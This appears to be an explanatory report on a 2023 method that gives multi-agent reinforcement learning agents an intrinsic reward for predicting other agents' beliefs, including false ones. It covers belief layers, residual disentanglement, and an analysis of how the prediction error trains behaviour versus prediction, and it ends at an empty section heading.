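# Rewarding reinforcement learning agents for predicting each other's beliefs

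## Beliefs about beliefs, and rewards added to the task

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment, and how well each one does depends on what the others do. Their behaviour depends on their beliefs, which may be false. In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) proposed giving an agent extra reward for correctly predicting what the other agents believe, including their false beliefs. They tested the idea in one small game of deception, in which a team of agents knows more than its adversary about which of two landmarks is the target. The proposal draws on reward design in machine learning and on the psychology of how children learn that other people can be wrong.

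### Agents, policies and returns

At each step an agent receives an observation, chooses an action and collects a reward, which is simply a number. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action, or into a probability for each possible action; in current work the policy is usually a neural network. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, meaning one run of the task from start to finish. The value of a policy is the return that it brings on average. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the value of a policy π from a starting state s₀ as

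$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0\right]$$

where R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and the expectation averages over chance in the environment and in the policy. Many versions also multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1, so that a reward counts for less the longer it takes to arrive. Learning is the search for a policy of high value.

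In most multi-agent tasks, no agent sees everything. If two agents move through a building and only one has tried a certain door, what that agent found out is part of the true state of the environment, but the other agent has no direct access to it. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) therefore defines each agent's policy on its own history of actions and observations. The history matters because an agent that tried the door ten steps ago no longer sees it, and a policy that uses only the latest observation can do arbitrarily worse than one with a memory.

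Partial observation also makes the problem very large. With two possible observations and two actions per step, an agent can face 31 different observation histories within five steps. That gives it 2³¹ deterministic policies, about two billion, and a pair of such agents has 2⁶² joint policies. Practical algorithms let the agents play and improve the policies from the resulting samples, rather than searching this space exhaustively.

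Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard algorithm of this kind, and Oguntola and colleagues used a multi-agent version of it. The agents first play a batch of episodes with their current policies. For each action, the algorithm then compares the outcome with the estimate that a separate network, the critic, made for that situation. It makes the action more likely in similar situations if the outcome was better than the estimate, and less likely if it was worse. PPO's distinguishing feature is a limit on the size of each update. With a limit of 20 per cent, for instance, if the old policy chose an action with probability 0.30, raising that probability above 0.36 brings no further gain in the training objective until the agents have played a new batch of episodes.

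Multi-agent PPO is one of a family of methods that use centralised training and decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm may use information that no single agent has, such as the true state or the other agents' observations. The critic can use all of this information because it is needed only for training. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations. According to Amato, these methods are the most common multi-agent methods. They fit cooperative tasks best, where all agents share one reward, but they can also work in competitive or mixed tasks, depending on what information the designer assumes is available. A reward based on beliefs requires centralised training because the algorithm must know what an agent believes to score another agent's guess about it, and during training it can read that belief directly from the agent's network.

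### Curiosity, its opposite, and auxiliary losses

The task itself may reward an agent rarely, or in a way that gives little guidance. Designers therefore often add an intrinsic reward, a bonus for some kind of behaviour that the task does not itself pay for. The agent then learns from the sum

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{intrinsic}}$$

in which the designer chooses the weight λ. If λ is zero, only the task counts. If λ is too large, the agent may pursue the bonus at the expense of the task.

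Curiosity is the best-known example of a reward added to the task. A curious agent trains a model to predict what it will observe after each action, and it receives a bonus that grows with the model's error. This encourages the agent to explore unfamiliar states. The bonus is close to zero in a corridor the agent has walked a hundred times, because the model's predictions there are nearly always right, but it is high behind a door the agent has never opened. After some visits the model improves there and the bonus fades, so the agent explores elsewhere.

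A reward for low prediction error creates the opposite incentive. *ELIGN* (2022), short for "expectation alignment", uses such a reward in groups of agents. Each agent learns a model that predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. An agent then earns more the closer its actual next observation is to what its neighbours would have expected of it. Since it cannot see everything a neighbour sees, it estimates the neighbour's expectation from the part of the neighbour's view that they share. *ELIGN* rewards the agent whose behaviour matches the prediction, whereas the 2023 proposal rewards the agent that makes the prediction, and that prediction concerns beliefs instead of observations.

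A curiosity bonus equal to an agent's prediction error makes a situation less attractive as the agent learns to predict it, while a bonus equal to minus the error makes it more attractive. If practice reduces the error from 0.8 to 0.1, the first bonus falls from 0.8 to 0.1 and the second rises from −0.8 to −0.1. The agent can increase the second bonus by learning to predict better, but also by staying in situations that are easy to predict.

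An auxiliary loss is a more direct way than a reward to make a network predict well. A loss measures how far a network's output is from the correct answer, and gradient descent reduces it by adjusting the network's weights in small steps. An auxiliary loss is an extra loss that the designer adds to the main training objective. Oguntola and colleagues use one to teach each agent facts about its environment. For predictions about other agents' beliefs, they chose a reward because they wanted the agent's estimates of value to favour situations in which those beliefs are predictable and will remain so.

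### Orders of belief

In these systems, a belief is an output of the agent's network that represents some fact about the environment, such as a probability of 0.9 that a door is locked. A first-order belief is an agent's own belief about such a fact. A second-order belief is an agent's prediction of another agent's first-order belief.

Suppose a door is locked, but agent A thinks it is unlocked. A has a false first-order belief, meaning one that does not match the environment. Ideally, agent B has the first-order belief that the door is locked and the second-order belief that A thinks it is unlocked. Oguntola and colleagues swap B's two beliefs when they give this example. This must be a slip, because they say just before it that a correct second-order belief predicts the other agent's false belief.

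False beliefs matter here because they distinguish predicting another agent's beliefs from describing the world. If A correctly believed that the door was locked, B could predict that belief by attributing its own to A, without knowing anything about what A had seen. This shortcut fails only when A is mistaken, or at least less well informed than B.

Psychologists call the ability to represent what others believe, want or intend theory of mind, and they count its orders differently, starting at zero. In *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind* (Arslan, Hohenberger and Verbrugge, 2017), a person who thinks there is a newspaper on the table is reasoning at order zero. Thinking that Jessica knows about the newspaper is first-order theory of mind, and thinking that Jack believes that Jessica knows is second-order. The two vocabularies correspond as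 follows when applied to the door.

| What B believes | Term in the 2023 paper | Term in psychology |
|---|---|---|
| The door is locked | First-order belief | Zero-order theory of mind |
| A thinks the door is unlocked | Second-order belief | First-order theory of mind |
| A thinks that C thinks the door is unlocked | None; the method does not go this far | Second-order theory of mind |

A reader from psychology could therefore easily overrate what the 2023 agents have to do. Their second-order predictions correspond to the ordinary false-belief test, not the harder tests in which children say what John thinks Mary thinks. The numbering of orders also varies within reinforcement learning. In *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent's estimate of whether its partner will cooperate is a "zero-order" belief, and its estimate of what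 the partner believes about the agent is "first-order".

*Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) gives a story that shows both levels. Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room, and his sister Ayla moves it to a toy box. A child passes the first-order test by answering that Murat will look for it in the drawer. In the second-order version, Murat sees the move through the window, but Ayla does not notice him. The child is then asked where Ayla thinks Murat will look, and the correct answer is again the drawer.

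A child who says "toy box" in the second-order version may be naming the chocolate's actual location or the place where Murat really believes it to be. The experimenters therefore used a variant in which the mother in the story later moves the chocolate to a TV stand, so that each way of reasoning leads to a different place. Only 17 per cent of the answers from 72 five- and six-year-olds were correct. Among the wrong answers, 65 per cent named the place where the character in Murat's role really believed the object to be, and 29 per cent named its actual location. Most of the children who failed could follow one person's belief but did not consider what someone else thought that belief was.

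### From children to neural networks

The term "theory of mind" goes back to 1978, when the primatologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has one. According to OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, the question soon led researchers to ask when children acquire a theory of mind. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the classic test in 1983. Children watched a character put an object in one place, saw it move to another while the character was away, and had to show where the character would look on returning. According to the abstract, reproduced on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both of two such sketches, compared with 57 per cent of four- to six-year-olds and 86 per cent of six- to nine-year-olds.

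The same study then continued the story, with the character now wanting either to mislead a rival or to help a friend. A character who is wrong about where the object is and tries to lie about it will send the rival to its actual location. Children who had passed the first part got this right 85 per cent of the time, so they could use the false belief to work out what the character would do next. Researchers still dispute whether infants or apes understand false beliefs, and OECS reports that most still think children develop theory of mind in the preschool years.

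Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, applied the test to neural networks. Their network, the ToMnet, observed artificial agents in small grid mazes and was trained by supervised learning to predict their behavior. It received recordings of an agent's past episodes, from which it could learn that agent's habits, and the current episode so far. Its targets included the agent's next action and the object the agent would eventually collect.

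Rabinowitz and colleagues produced false beliefs by giving agents a limited field of view, typically five squares by five, and a task in two stages. An agent had to reach a subgoal and then collect the object it preferred. When it stepped on the subgoal, there was a 10 per cent chance that the other objects would swap places. Agents became much less likely to turn back to where their preferred object had been if the swap happened in view, but not if it happened out of view. The ToMnet's input showed the whole maze, including the objects' true locations, yet it predicted this pattern in agents that were not in its training data. It somewhat overestimated the influence of distant swaps. It predicted the same pattern even when the training recordings contained no swaps. The researchers thought that observing competent agents with limited sight was enough to produce this result, without any special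 feature of the network.

Until then, the ToMnet had predicted only behaviour. In a further experiment, the researchers trained the agents to report where they believed each object to be, and trained the ToMnet to predict these reports from the agents' behaviour. It learned that agents with a narrower view more often report false beliefs. This is close to what the 2023 paper calls second-order belief prediction. However, the reports were an extra output from the agent's memory and had no causal role in its choice of action, so predicting them correctly is not quite the same as correctly explaining why the agent moved.

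Rabinowitz and colleagues also doubted that the method would scale as it stood, because it requires access to other agents' beliefs during training and because no system can predict beliefs about every aspect of the world. On the first point, Cuzzolin (2026) argues in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* that true information about human mental states is unavailable in any realistic setting. Designers of simulated agents avoid this problem only because they can build the agents to state their beliefs.

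The ToMnet's only task was prediction, and Rabinowitz and colleagues left it to future work to place such a network inside agents that have to act among others. Oguntola and colleagues studied agents in that situation. They were concerned that an agent that does well at a social task may have found some simple rule that happens to work, which makes it hard to tell from its success whether it has learned anything about other minds. They therefore trained the agents to predict beliefs and used the quality of the predictions as a signal for learning the task, rather than training agents on a task in the hope that a theory of mind would emerge. They wanted to find out whether modelling other agents' beliefs can serve as an intrinsic reward that improves performance in multi-agent settings.

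## How the 2023 method works, step by step

An ordinary policy network turns an observation into an action through layers of numbers that have no assigned meaning. Even a designer who can inspect every number in agent A's network cannot look up whether A thinks the door is locked, so a training program has no readable belief to compare with another agent's prediction. Oguntola and colleagues therefore built beliefs into the policy. Most of their method concerns this step. The reward comes afterwards and takes two lines of mathematics.

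### Beliefs as a layer of the network

Two of the four researchers had worked on a related problem before, with people rather than artificial agents. In *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind*, Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara (2021) built a system that observes a person on a search-and-rescue mission in the video game Minecraft and predicts which room or injured victim the person will go to next. A belief module estimates what the player thinks is where, a desire module uses this to infer where the player intends to go, and an action module works out the moves to get there. The belief and action modules follow hand-written rules, while the desire module is a neural network. To make that network interpretable, the researchers aligned directions in one of its layers with ten concepts, such as "critical victim in field of view" or whether the experimenters had told the player what a warning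 beep meant.

They trained the system on recordings of 75 missions, holding back a fifth of them for testing. Adding the concepts raised its prediction accuracy from 73 to 84 per cent. But accuracy fell to 69 per cent when the researchers left out the concepts about what the players had been told, and to 41 per cent when they also left out the mission timer. A layer organised around a poor list of concepts can evidently make predictions less accurate than using no concepts at all, and the 2023 method includes a component to deal with this.

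The 2023 design is a variant of the concept bottleneck. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to grade arthritis from knee X-rays in two stages. The first stage predicts ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs or a narrow joint space, and the second computes the grade from those ten numbers alone. Radiologists have to label the features in the training data, but not in new X-rays. Restricting the second stage to these features had little effect on accuracy. The two-stage networks graded knees slightly more accurately than ordinary ones, and in a second task, identifying bird species in photographs, the best of them was wrong 20 per cent of the time, compared with 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network.

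The second stage of a bottleneck receives only the labelled features, so a user can change one of them and see how the grade changes. The same edit would do nothing in a network that predicts the features only as an extra output, because the grade does not depend on that output. The agents that Rabinowitz and colleagues trained to report their beliefs had this weakness, since their moves did not depend on their reports.

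Oguntola and colleagues insert such a layer into each agent's policy. It takes the agent's observation, a vector x, and outputs a belief vector b with an entry for each fact on the designer's list. An auxiliary loss compares b with the true values b′, which the simulator provides:

$$L_{\text{belief}} = \begin{cases} \text{MSE}(\mathbf{b}, \mathbf{b}') & \text{for continuous beliefs} \\ \text{CE}(\mathbf{b}, \mathbf{b}') & \text{for discrete beliefs} \end{cases}$$

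MSE is the mean squared error, which suits a quantity such as a distance. CE is the cross-entropy, which suits a question with a fixed set of answers. For a single yes-or-no question, cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability the agent assigned to the right answer. If the door is locked, a belief of 0.9 in "locked" gives a cross-entropy of about 0.11, and a belief of 0.2 gives about 1.61.

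The training target is the truth, even when an agent cannot know it. An agent minimizes this loss by outputting how often the door is locked in situations that look the same to it. If a well-trained agent A outputs 0.2, the door is locked in about one of every five such situations, and in that one A has a false belief. False beliefs therefore arise from incomplete observations, and the designer does not have to train them in.

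### The residual, and keeping the beliefs out of it

A list of beliefs seldom includes everything a good policy needs. For example, an agent that knows a door is locked may still need to know where the key is. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, measured the effect of such gaps on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, using 20 broad categories as the concepts. A network that had to classify images using only its predicted categories got 11 per cent right. Giving it the true categories raised this only to 20 per cent, because each category contains five classes.

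To fix this, the policy computes a second vector, the residual z, from the same observation and places it next to b. It can use z for anything the list of beliefs omits. With a residual, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose to 60 per cent.

But nothing so far prevents z from also containing the beliefs, in which case the rest of the policy could take all its information from z and ignore b. Zabounidis and colleagues tested for this by replacing each image's predicted categories with those of another random image. With an unrestricted residual, accuracy fell only from 60 to 59 per cent. The categories could still be read in the network, but they had almost no influence on its answers. This would be a serious fault in a belief-prediction reward, because agents would earn rewards for predicting "beliefs" that have no bearing on what the other agents do.

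Oguntola and colleagues therefore penalise the mutual information between b and z, a measure of how much one of them reveals about the other:

$$I(B;Z) = D_{KL}\left(\mathbb{P}_{BZ} \,\|\, \mathbb{P}_B \otimes \mathbb{P}_Z\right)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares how often each pair of b and z values occurs with how often that pair would occur if b and z were statistically independent. The result is zero if and only if b and z are independent.

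Calculating mutual information exactly requires the full distributions, but training yields only samples. The researchers instead use an upper bound from *CLUB* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2020), which stands for "contrastive log-ratio upper bound". Most earlier estimates of mutual information were lower bounds, which are of little use for reducing it because a lower bound can fall while the true value stays high. If an upper bound falls close to zero, the true value must be close to zero too.

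The substitute requires an additional network, q, which predicts the residual from the beliefs. Training then uses two losses, one for the weights θ of q and one for the weights σ of the policy:

$$L_q(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{p_\sigma(\mathbf{b},\mathbf{z})}\left[\log q_\theta(\mathbf{z}\mid\mathbf{b})\right]$$

$$L_{\text{residual}}(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{p_\sigma(\mathbf{b},\mathbf{z})}\left[\log q_\theta(\mathbf{z}\mid\mathbf{b})\right] - \mathbb{E}_{p_\sigma(\mathbf{b})}\mathbb{E}_{p_\sigma(\mathbf{z})}\left[\log q_\theta(\mathbf{z}\mid\mathbf{b})\right]$$

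Lowering L_q makes q better at predicting the residual z from the beliefs b. L_residual measures how much b improves that prediction. Its first term is the average log-probability that q assigns to a residual given the beliefs from the same moment. From this it subtracts the same average for mismatched pairs, in which the beliefs and the residual come from different moments. If the beliefs help q predict the residual, the average is higher for matched pairs, and lowering L_residual changes the residual network until that difference disappears.

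Suppose b and z are each yes or no, both answers are equally common, and z copies b 90 per cent of the time. A well-trained q gives the copied answer a probability of 0.9, so its average log-probability is −0.325 on matched pairs. On mismatched pairs, which agree only half the time, the average is −1.204. The difference, 0.879, is well above the true mutual information of 0.368, so the upper bound is valid but loose. If z is independent of b, the best q can do is give each answer a probability of 0.5, so both averages are −0.693 and the loss is zero.

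Cheng and colleagues prove that the bound holds when q is exact. With a learned q the bound can fail, but they show that when it does, the estimate differs from the true mutual information by less than the error of q. The accuracy of the penalty therefore depends on q, which has to stay accurate as the policy changes throughout training.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), separated the concept and residual vectors by whitening, which removes the correlations among all their entries. Correlation captures only linear relationships, so the residual can still depend on a belief in a nonlinear way. Whitening also pushes the beliefs to be uncorrelated with each other, although many facts are naturally related. For example, a locked door is usually also closed. The mutual-information penalty applies only between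 b and z, so it doesn't constrain the relationships within each.

The image experiments give some idea of how well the penalty works. With it, swapping in random categories cut accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 60 to 8 per cent, so the network now relied on the categories. On the bird photographs, where the concepts are attributes such as wing colour, the same test cut accuracy from 76 to 19 per cent. A network without any residual fell to 2 per cent, so some information about the attributes was still leaking through the residual. The penalty also slightly reduced ordinary accuracy, which was 76 per cent on the birds and 67 per cent on the knee X-rays, compared with 79 and 72 per cent with an unrestricted residual. *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2026), a later study on five datasets, reports that the penalty restores the network's reliance on concepts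 without reducing predictive performance. Oguntola and colleagues did not publish a comparable swap test for their game-playing agents, so how far those agents relied on b is unknown.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that an entry of the concept layer may also carry far more information than its concept. The loss requires only that the concept be recoverable from the entry, so in the worst case the entry could encode the whole input. This is most likely when the main task also shapes the concept layer, because extra information there improves performance. The 2023 method trains the belief layer only on the true facts, so the main task does not push extra information into it.

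### From beliefs to actions

The policy joins b and z into one vector and feeds it to the remaining layers, which output a probability for each action. PPO trains these layers with the objective

$$L_{\text{PPO}}(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\right)\right]$$

Here ρ is the probability of the chosen action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. A is the advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than the critic's estimate. The clip function keeps the ratio ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which is the limit on update size described earlier.

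The published formula gives the range as 1 + ε to 1 + ε, which must be a misprint. If the formula were used as printed, the error would not affect actions that turned out better than expected. For an action that turned out worse, the objective would be flat unless the action's probability had already risen past the limit, so the agents would learn almost nothing from bad outcomes.

The complete objective for the policy adds the two other losses, with weights α, β and γ that the designer chooses:

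$$L_{\text{policy}} = -\alpha L_{\text{PPO}} + \beta L_{\text{belief}} + \gamma L_{\text{residual}}$$

The minus sign corrects the plus that Oguntola and colleagues print, since training is meant to increase L_PPO and decrease the other two terms. For each batch of experience, the algorithm changes the policy to lower L_policy and changes q to lower L_q. The researchers note that another reinforcement learning algorithm could replace PPO.

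### Predicting what the others believe

Up to this point each agent has beliefs only about its environment. To add second-order beliefs, the researchers extend the belief network with a second output, f(x), which has one row for each of the K agents. The agent's prediction of what agent i believes is

$$\mathbf{B}_i = \mathbf{b} + f(\mathbf{x})_i$$

All agents have beliefs about the same list of facts, so the two vectors can be added entry by entry. When f is zero, the agent predicts that every other agent shares its beliefs. This shortcut works as long as the others are equally well informed. f has to learn when another agent's information differs from the agent's own, and by how much.

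The belief-prediction reward is minus the average error of these predictions, where b⁽ⁱ⁾ is the belief vector that agent i's own network outputs:

$$r_{\text{tom}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \text{MSE}\left(\mathbf{B}_i, \mathbf{b}^{(i)}\right), \qquad r = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{tom}}$$

For discrete beliefs, cross-entropy replaces the squared error.

Suppose there are two agents and the only belief on the list is whether the door is locked. B has seen the lock and gives "locked" a probability of 0.9, while A gives it 0.2. The sum covers all K agents, including B, but B's error about its own belief is zero here. If f is zero, B predicts that A's belief is 0.9. The squared error is 0.7² = 0.49, and dividing by two gives a reward of −0.245. If B's network has learned a correction of −0.6 for A, the prediction is 0.3, the squared error is 0.01 and the reward is −0.005.

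The reward is never positive, so an agent can at best avoid a penalty. It compares only B's prediction with A's belief, so it does not depend directly on whether the door is really locked. Since the formula averages over all agents, an error in predicting one agent's false belief counts for less in a larger group. If B made the same error of 0.49 about one agent out of ten and none about the others, the reward would be −0.049.

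The example uses squared error to keep the arithmetic simple, but "locked or not" is a discrete belief, for which the published formula uses cross-entropy. With A's belief as the target, the error about A is then 1.86 without the correction and 0.53 with it. Even a perfect prediction of 0.2 would have an error of 0.50, because cross-entropy can never fall below the uncertainty in the belief being predicted. If A's belief were 0.01, a perfect prediction would have an error of only 0.06. B's own uncertainty affects its reward in the same way, through the term for its own belief. With discrete beliefs, an agent therefore gets a higher reward when it and the others are more certain, whether or not they are right.

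### Which signals reach which network

Agents could easily exploit the reward if training on it could change the beliefs being predicted. The algorithm scores B's prediction against a number that A's network outputs. If A and B were teammates and training could adjust A's belief layer to increase the team's reward, A could output 0.5 for every door. B could then predict A's output perfectly, but that output would no longer be related to the doors. In a competitive game, A might instead produce erratic outputs that make its opponent's predictions fail.

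Oguntola and colleagues prevent this by blocking the gradients of the policy and the reward from the first-order belief network. Only L_belief changes that network, and it depends only on the true facts. L_residual is also a function of b, so its gradient has to be blocked there too. They add that, together with the penalty on the residual, this leaves the agent's best estimate of the listed facts as the policy's only source of information about them. The penalty did not remove all leakage in the image experiments, so this is better read as the aim of the design than as a guarantee.

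The block does not stop an agent from changing other agents' beliefs by legitimate means. B can unlock the door in front of A or go and look at what A is looking at. The researchers want the reward to encourage some behaviour of this kind, so that an agent learns to observe the others or communicate with them to make their beliefs easier to predict.

The different parts of the system therefore learn from different signals.

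| Part | Output | What changes its weights | Role after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief layer | b, beliefs about the environment | L_belief only | Input to the action layers |
| Residual network | z, other useful information | L_PPO and L_residual | Input to the action layers |
| Action layers | A probability for each action | L_PPO | Choose the action |
| Network q | A guess at z from b | L_q | None |
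| Critic | An estimate of the return, including λ r_tom | The error of that estimate | None |
| f | Differences between own and others' beliefs | Not stated | Not stated |

Other agents' beliefs appear only in the reward, which is used only in training. After training, an agent computes b and z from its own observation and acts on them, so it can play with partners or opponents that have no belief layer, including people. During training, however, every agent whose beliefs count towards the reward must have a belief layer with the same list of facts.

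### What the designer must supply

The designer chooses the list of beliefs and sets up the simulator to provide the true value of each at every step. In the deception game, the two beliefs are which landmark is the target and how heavily each agent's distance from the target counts in its team's reward. Cross-entropy is a suitable loss for predicting the landmark, and squared error is suitable for the weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1.

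The program reads the correct answers for second-order beliefs from the other agents' belief layers, so these beliefs need no separate labels. This isn't possible with people, who have no such layer. In the Minecraft study, the researchers could label what was in a player's field of view directly from the recordings, but they needed separate information about which instructions the player had received to label whether the player knew what the beep meant.

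Each new environment needs a new list of beliefs. The list affects both the policy's performance and the reward, which covers only the beliefs on the list. If the list includes the door's lock but not a guard's position, B gets no reward for realising that A has not noticed the guard. The residual can make up for a missing belief when the agent chooses its own actions, but the reward does not use the residual.

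### Details that remain open

Oguntola and colleagues presented the method as a poster at a workshop of the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning. Their short paper omits several details needed to repeat the work, including the value of λ. In the door example, learning the correction is worth 0.24 per step before weighting. A λ of 0.01 would reduce that to 0.0024, which the task reward could easily outweigh, while a λ of 10 would increase it to 2.4.

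They also do not specify the scale on which the network adds b and f. If both are probabilities, as in the door example, the sum can fall outside the range from 0 to 1: a belief of 0.9 and a correction of 0.3 make 1.2, for which the cross-entropy of a yes-or-no belief is undefined. The usual solution is to add logits, the unbounded scores that a network converts into probabilities at the end. Koh and colleagues used logits to connect the two stages of some of their networks. On the logit scale, the same correction of −0.6 would move B's prediction only from 0.9 to 0.83, and reaching A's belief of 0.2 would take a correction of about −3.6.

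It is also unclear whether the agents have memory, since the equations take a single observation x and the researchers do not mention any record of earlier ones. Without memory, B would have to predict a belief that A formed earlier from signs of it in the present situation, such as where A is standing.

The largest gap concerns how f learns. The second-order predictions have no direct loss, and the researchers name only b and z as inputs to the layers that choose the action. PPO changes a network's weights based on how they affect the probabilities of actions. If f doesn't affect those probabilities and has no loss of its own, the reward measures how good its predictions are but provides no gradient to improve them.

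## What changes when the prediction error is a loss, a reward or both

Whether f ever improves depends on how the prediction error enters training. Using the error as a reward changes what an agent does, while using it as a loss changes what the agent predicts. Oguntola and colleagues explain their choice of a reward in one sentence and do not derive its consequences. The derivation and worked examples below are this report's own and apply general results about gradients and reward design to the 2023 method. This analysis can identify the behaviour that the reward favours, but only experiments can measure how far trained agents adopt it.

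### Two terms in the gradient

Let θ stand for all the weights of agent B, including those of f. An episode τ occurs with probability p(τ) and brings a total reward R(τ, θ). The reward depends on the episode, since A's beliefs are easier to predict in some situations than in others. It also depends directly on θ, since a better f would have earned more in the very same episode. Training should increase the average reward

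$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau,\theta)] = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau,\theta)$$

Both factors in the sum depend on θ, so the product rule gives two terms. Because ∇p equals p ∇log p, both are averages over episodes:

$$\nabla J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[R\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\right]}_{\text{behaviour term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla R(\tau,\theta)\right]}_{\text{prediction term}}$$

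*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives the same formula for any average in which a parameter affects both the probabilities and the quantity being averaged.

The behaviour term makes episodes with a high reward more probable. B can influence this only through its actions, so the term changes only the weights that affect B's action probabilities. The prediction term changes the weights so that the same episodes would have earned more reward. The task reward does not depend directly on θ, so the prediction term is λ times the supervised gradient that improves f.

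Using the prediction error only as an auxiliary loss keeps the prediction term and drops the behaviour term, and using it only as a reward under ordinary PPO does the reverse. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm that computes the advantages before differentiating the objective and treats them as fixed numbers. The belief error is part of those numbers, so no gradient passes back through it to f. However, if the agent's prediction is itself a sampled action, as when a language model writes down its guess, the behaviour term also trains the prediction.

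| How the error enters training | Effect on B's behaviour | Effect on f |
|---|---|---|
| Loss only | None, except through layers that f shares with the policy | Improves |
| Reward only, with PPO | B favours situations in which f is already accurate | No direct improvement |
| Both | B favours situations in which f is accurate | Improves |

A small example separates the two effects. Suppose B chooses whether to spend a one-step episode in a hall or in a yard, and there is no task reward. B believes with probability 0.9 that the door is locked. In the hall A has also seen the lock and believes the same, but in the yard A's belief is 0.2. If f starts at zero, B predicts 0.9 in both places. With two agents, squared error and λ = 1, B's reward is 0 in the hall and −0.245 in the yard. Write p for the probability that B chooses the yard, and c for the correction that f makes there. Then

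$$J = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,p\,(0.7 + c)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = -\tfrac{1}{2}(0.7+c)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial c} = -p\,(0.7+c)$$

At p = 0.5 and c = 0, the derivatives are −0.245 for p and −0.35 for c. Training with the reward alone uses only the derivative for p, so B visits the yard less often until it always chooses the hall. B then earns the highest possible belief reward, even though f is still zero and B has learned nothing about A's false belief. Training with the loss alone moves c to −0.7, which makes the prediction correct but doesn't change B's choice. With both, the outcome depends on whether f or B's policy learns faster. If f learns first, the yard is no longer worse than the hall. If B starts avoiding the yard first, c changes slowly because its gradient is proportional to p.

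The same choice arises when language models are trained by reinforcement learning. Training usually penalises a model for drifting from its original version, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and some programs put this penalty in the reward while others put it in the loss. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that differentiating the simplest estimate of the divergence as a loss gives a gradient that averages zero. The penalty then adds noise without limiting the drift, and in a small test problem the divergence grew.

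Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, fine-tuned two language models on mathematics problems and found that the simple estimate kept training stable when it was in the reward but caused instabilities when it was in the loss. With another common estimate, training collapsed when the penalty was in the reward and stayed stable when it was in the loss. They also note that putting an estimate in both places gives the correct gradient, up to a constant factor, if the model trains on its own current outputs. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) deliberately leaves out the behaviour term of a similar penalty because that term is noisy, and calls the rest an auxiliary loss.

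### The case for a reward, and why a loss is still needed

Oguntola and colleagues chose a reward to bias agents towards predictable situations, and the behaviour term does produce that bias. PPO credits an action with the rewards that come after it, so B can learn to walk to a window now because it can watch A from there later. A loss on f would improve B's guesses from wherever B stands, but would give B no reason to go to the window.

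This is a good argument for using a reward, but not against adding a loss. Without a loss, the agent seeks states where the current f is accurate, which are not necessarily the states where beliefs are predictable. If f starts near zero, the value estimates are higher for situations where everybody agrees with B, which require no theory of mind.

The program used for the 2023 paper may have done more than the equations show. Oguntola and colleagues say they block gradients "from the policy or reward" from reaching the first-order belief network. Ordinary PPO does not differentiate the reward, so there would be no reward gradient to block. Perhaps their program also differentiated the prediction error with respect to f, or perhaps the wording is loose.

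The repair is to add the same error to the training objective as a fourth term, with its own weight δ:

$$L_{\text{policy}} = -\alpha L_{\text{PPO}} + \beta L_{\text{belief}} + \gamma L_{\text{residual}} + \delta\, L_{\text{tom}}$$

L_tom is the average error in B's predictions of the others' beliefs. Its gradient should change only f, and the block on the first-order beliefs should apply to it too.

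*Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards* (Satsangi, Lim and colleagues, 2020) tests the combination of a loss and a reward with a single agent that tracks people in a shopping mall. At each step the agent picks one of ten cameras, and a second network predicts which of 2,500 grid cells a person occupies. A supervised cross-entropy loss trains the predictor, while the network that picks the camera earns 1 for each correct prediction and 0 otherwise. On 500 test tracks, the combination outperformed both a predictor trained on randomly chosen cameras, which amounts to using the loss alone, and an agent rewarded simply for choosing a camera that showed the person.

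The experiment supports rewarding an agent for going where it can predict well, as long as something other than that reward trains the predictor. But the agent predicted a fact about the world rather than another agent's beliefs, and prediction was its entire task, so the reward could not distract it from other goals. In multi-agent learning, *Wonder Wins Ways* (Pan, Liu and Wang, 2025) also separates training the predictor from rewarding the agents. A module that models the other agents' intentions learns from its own loss, and the agents earn an intrinsic reward for experiences that are informative for that module.

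### Informing others, watching them, or keeping them ignorant

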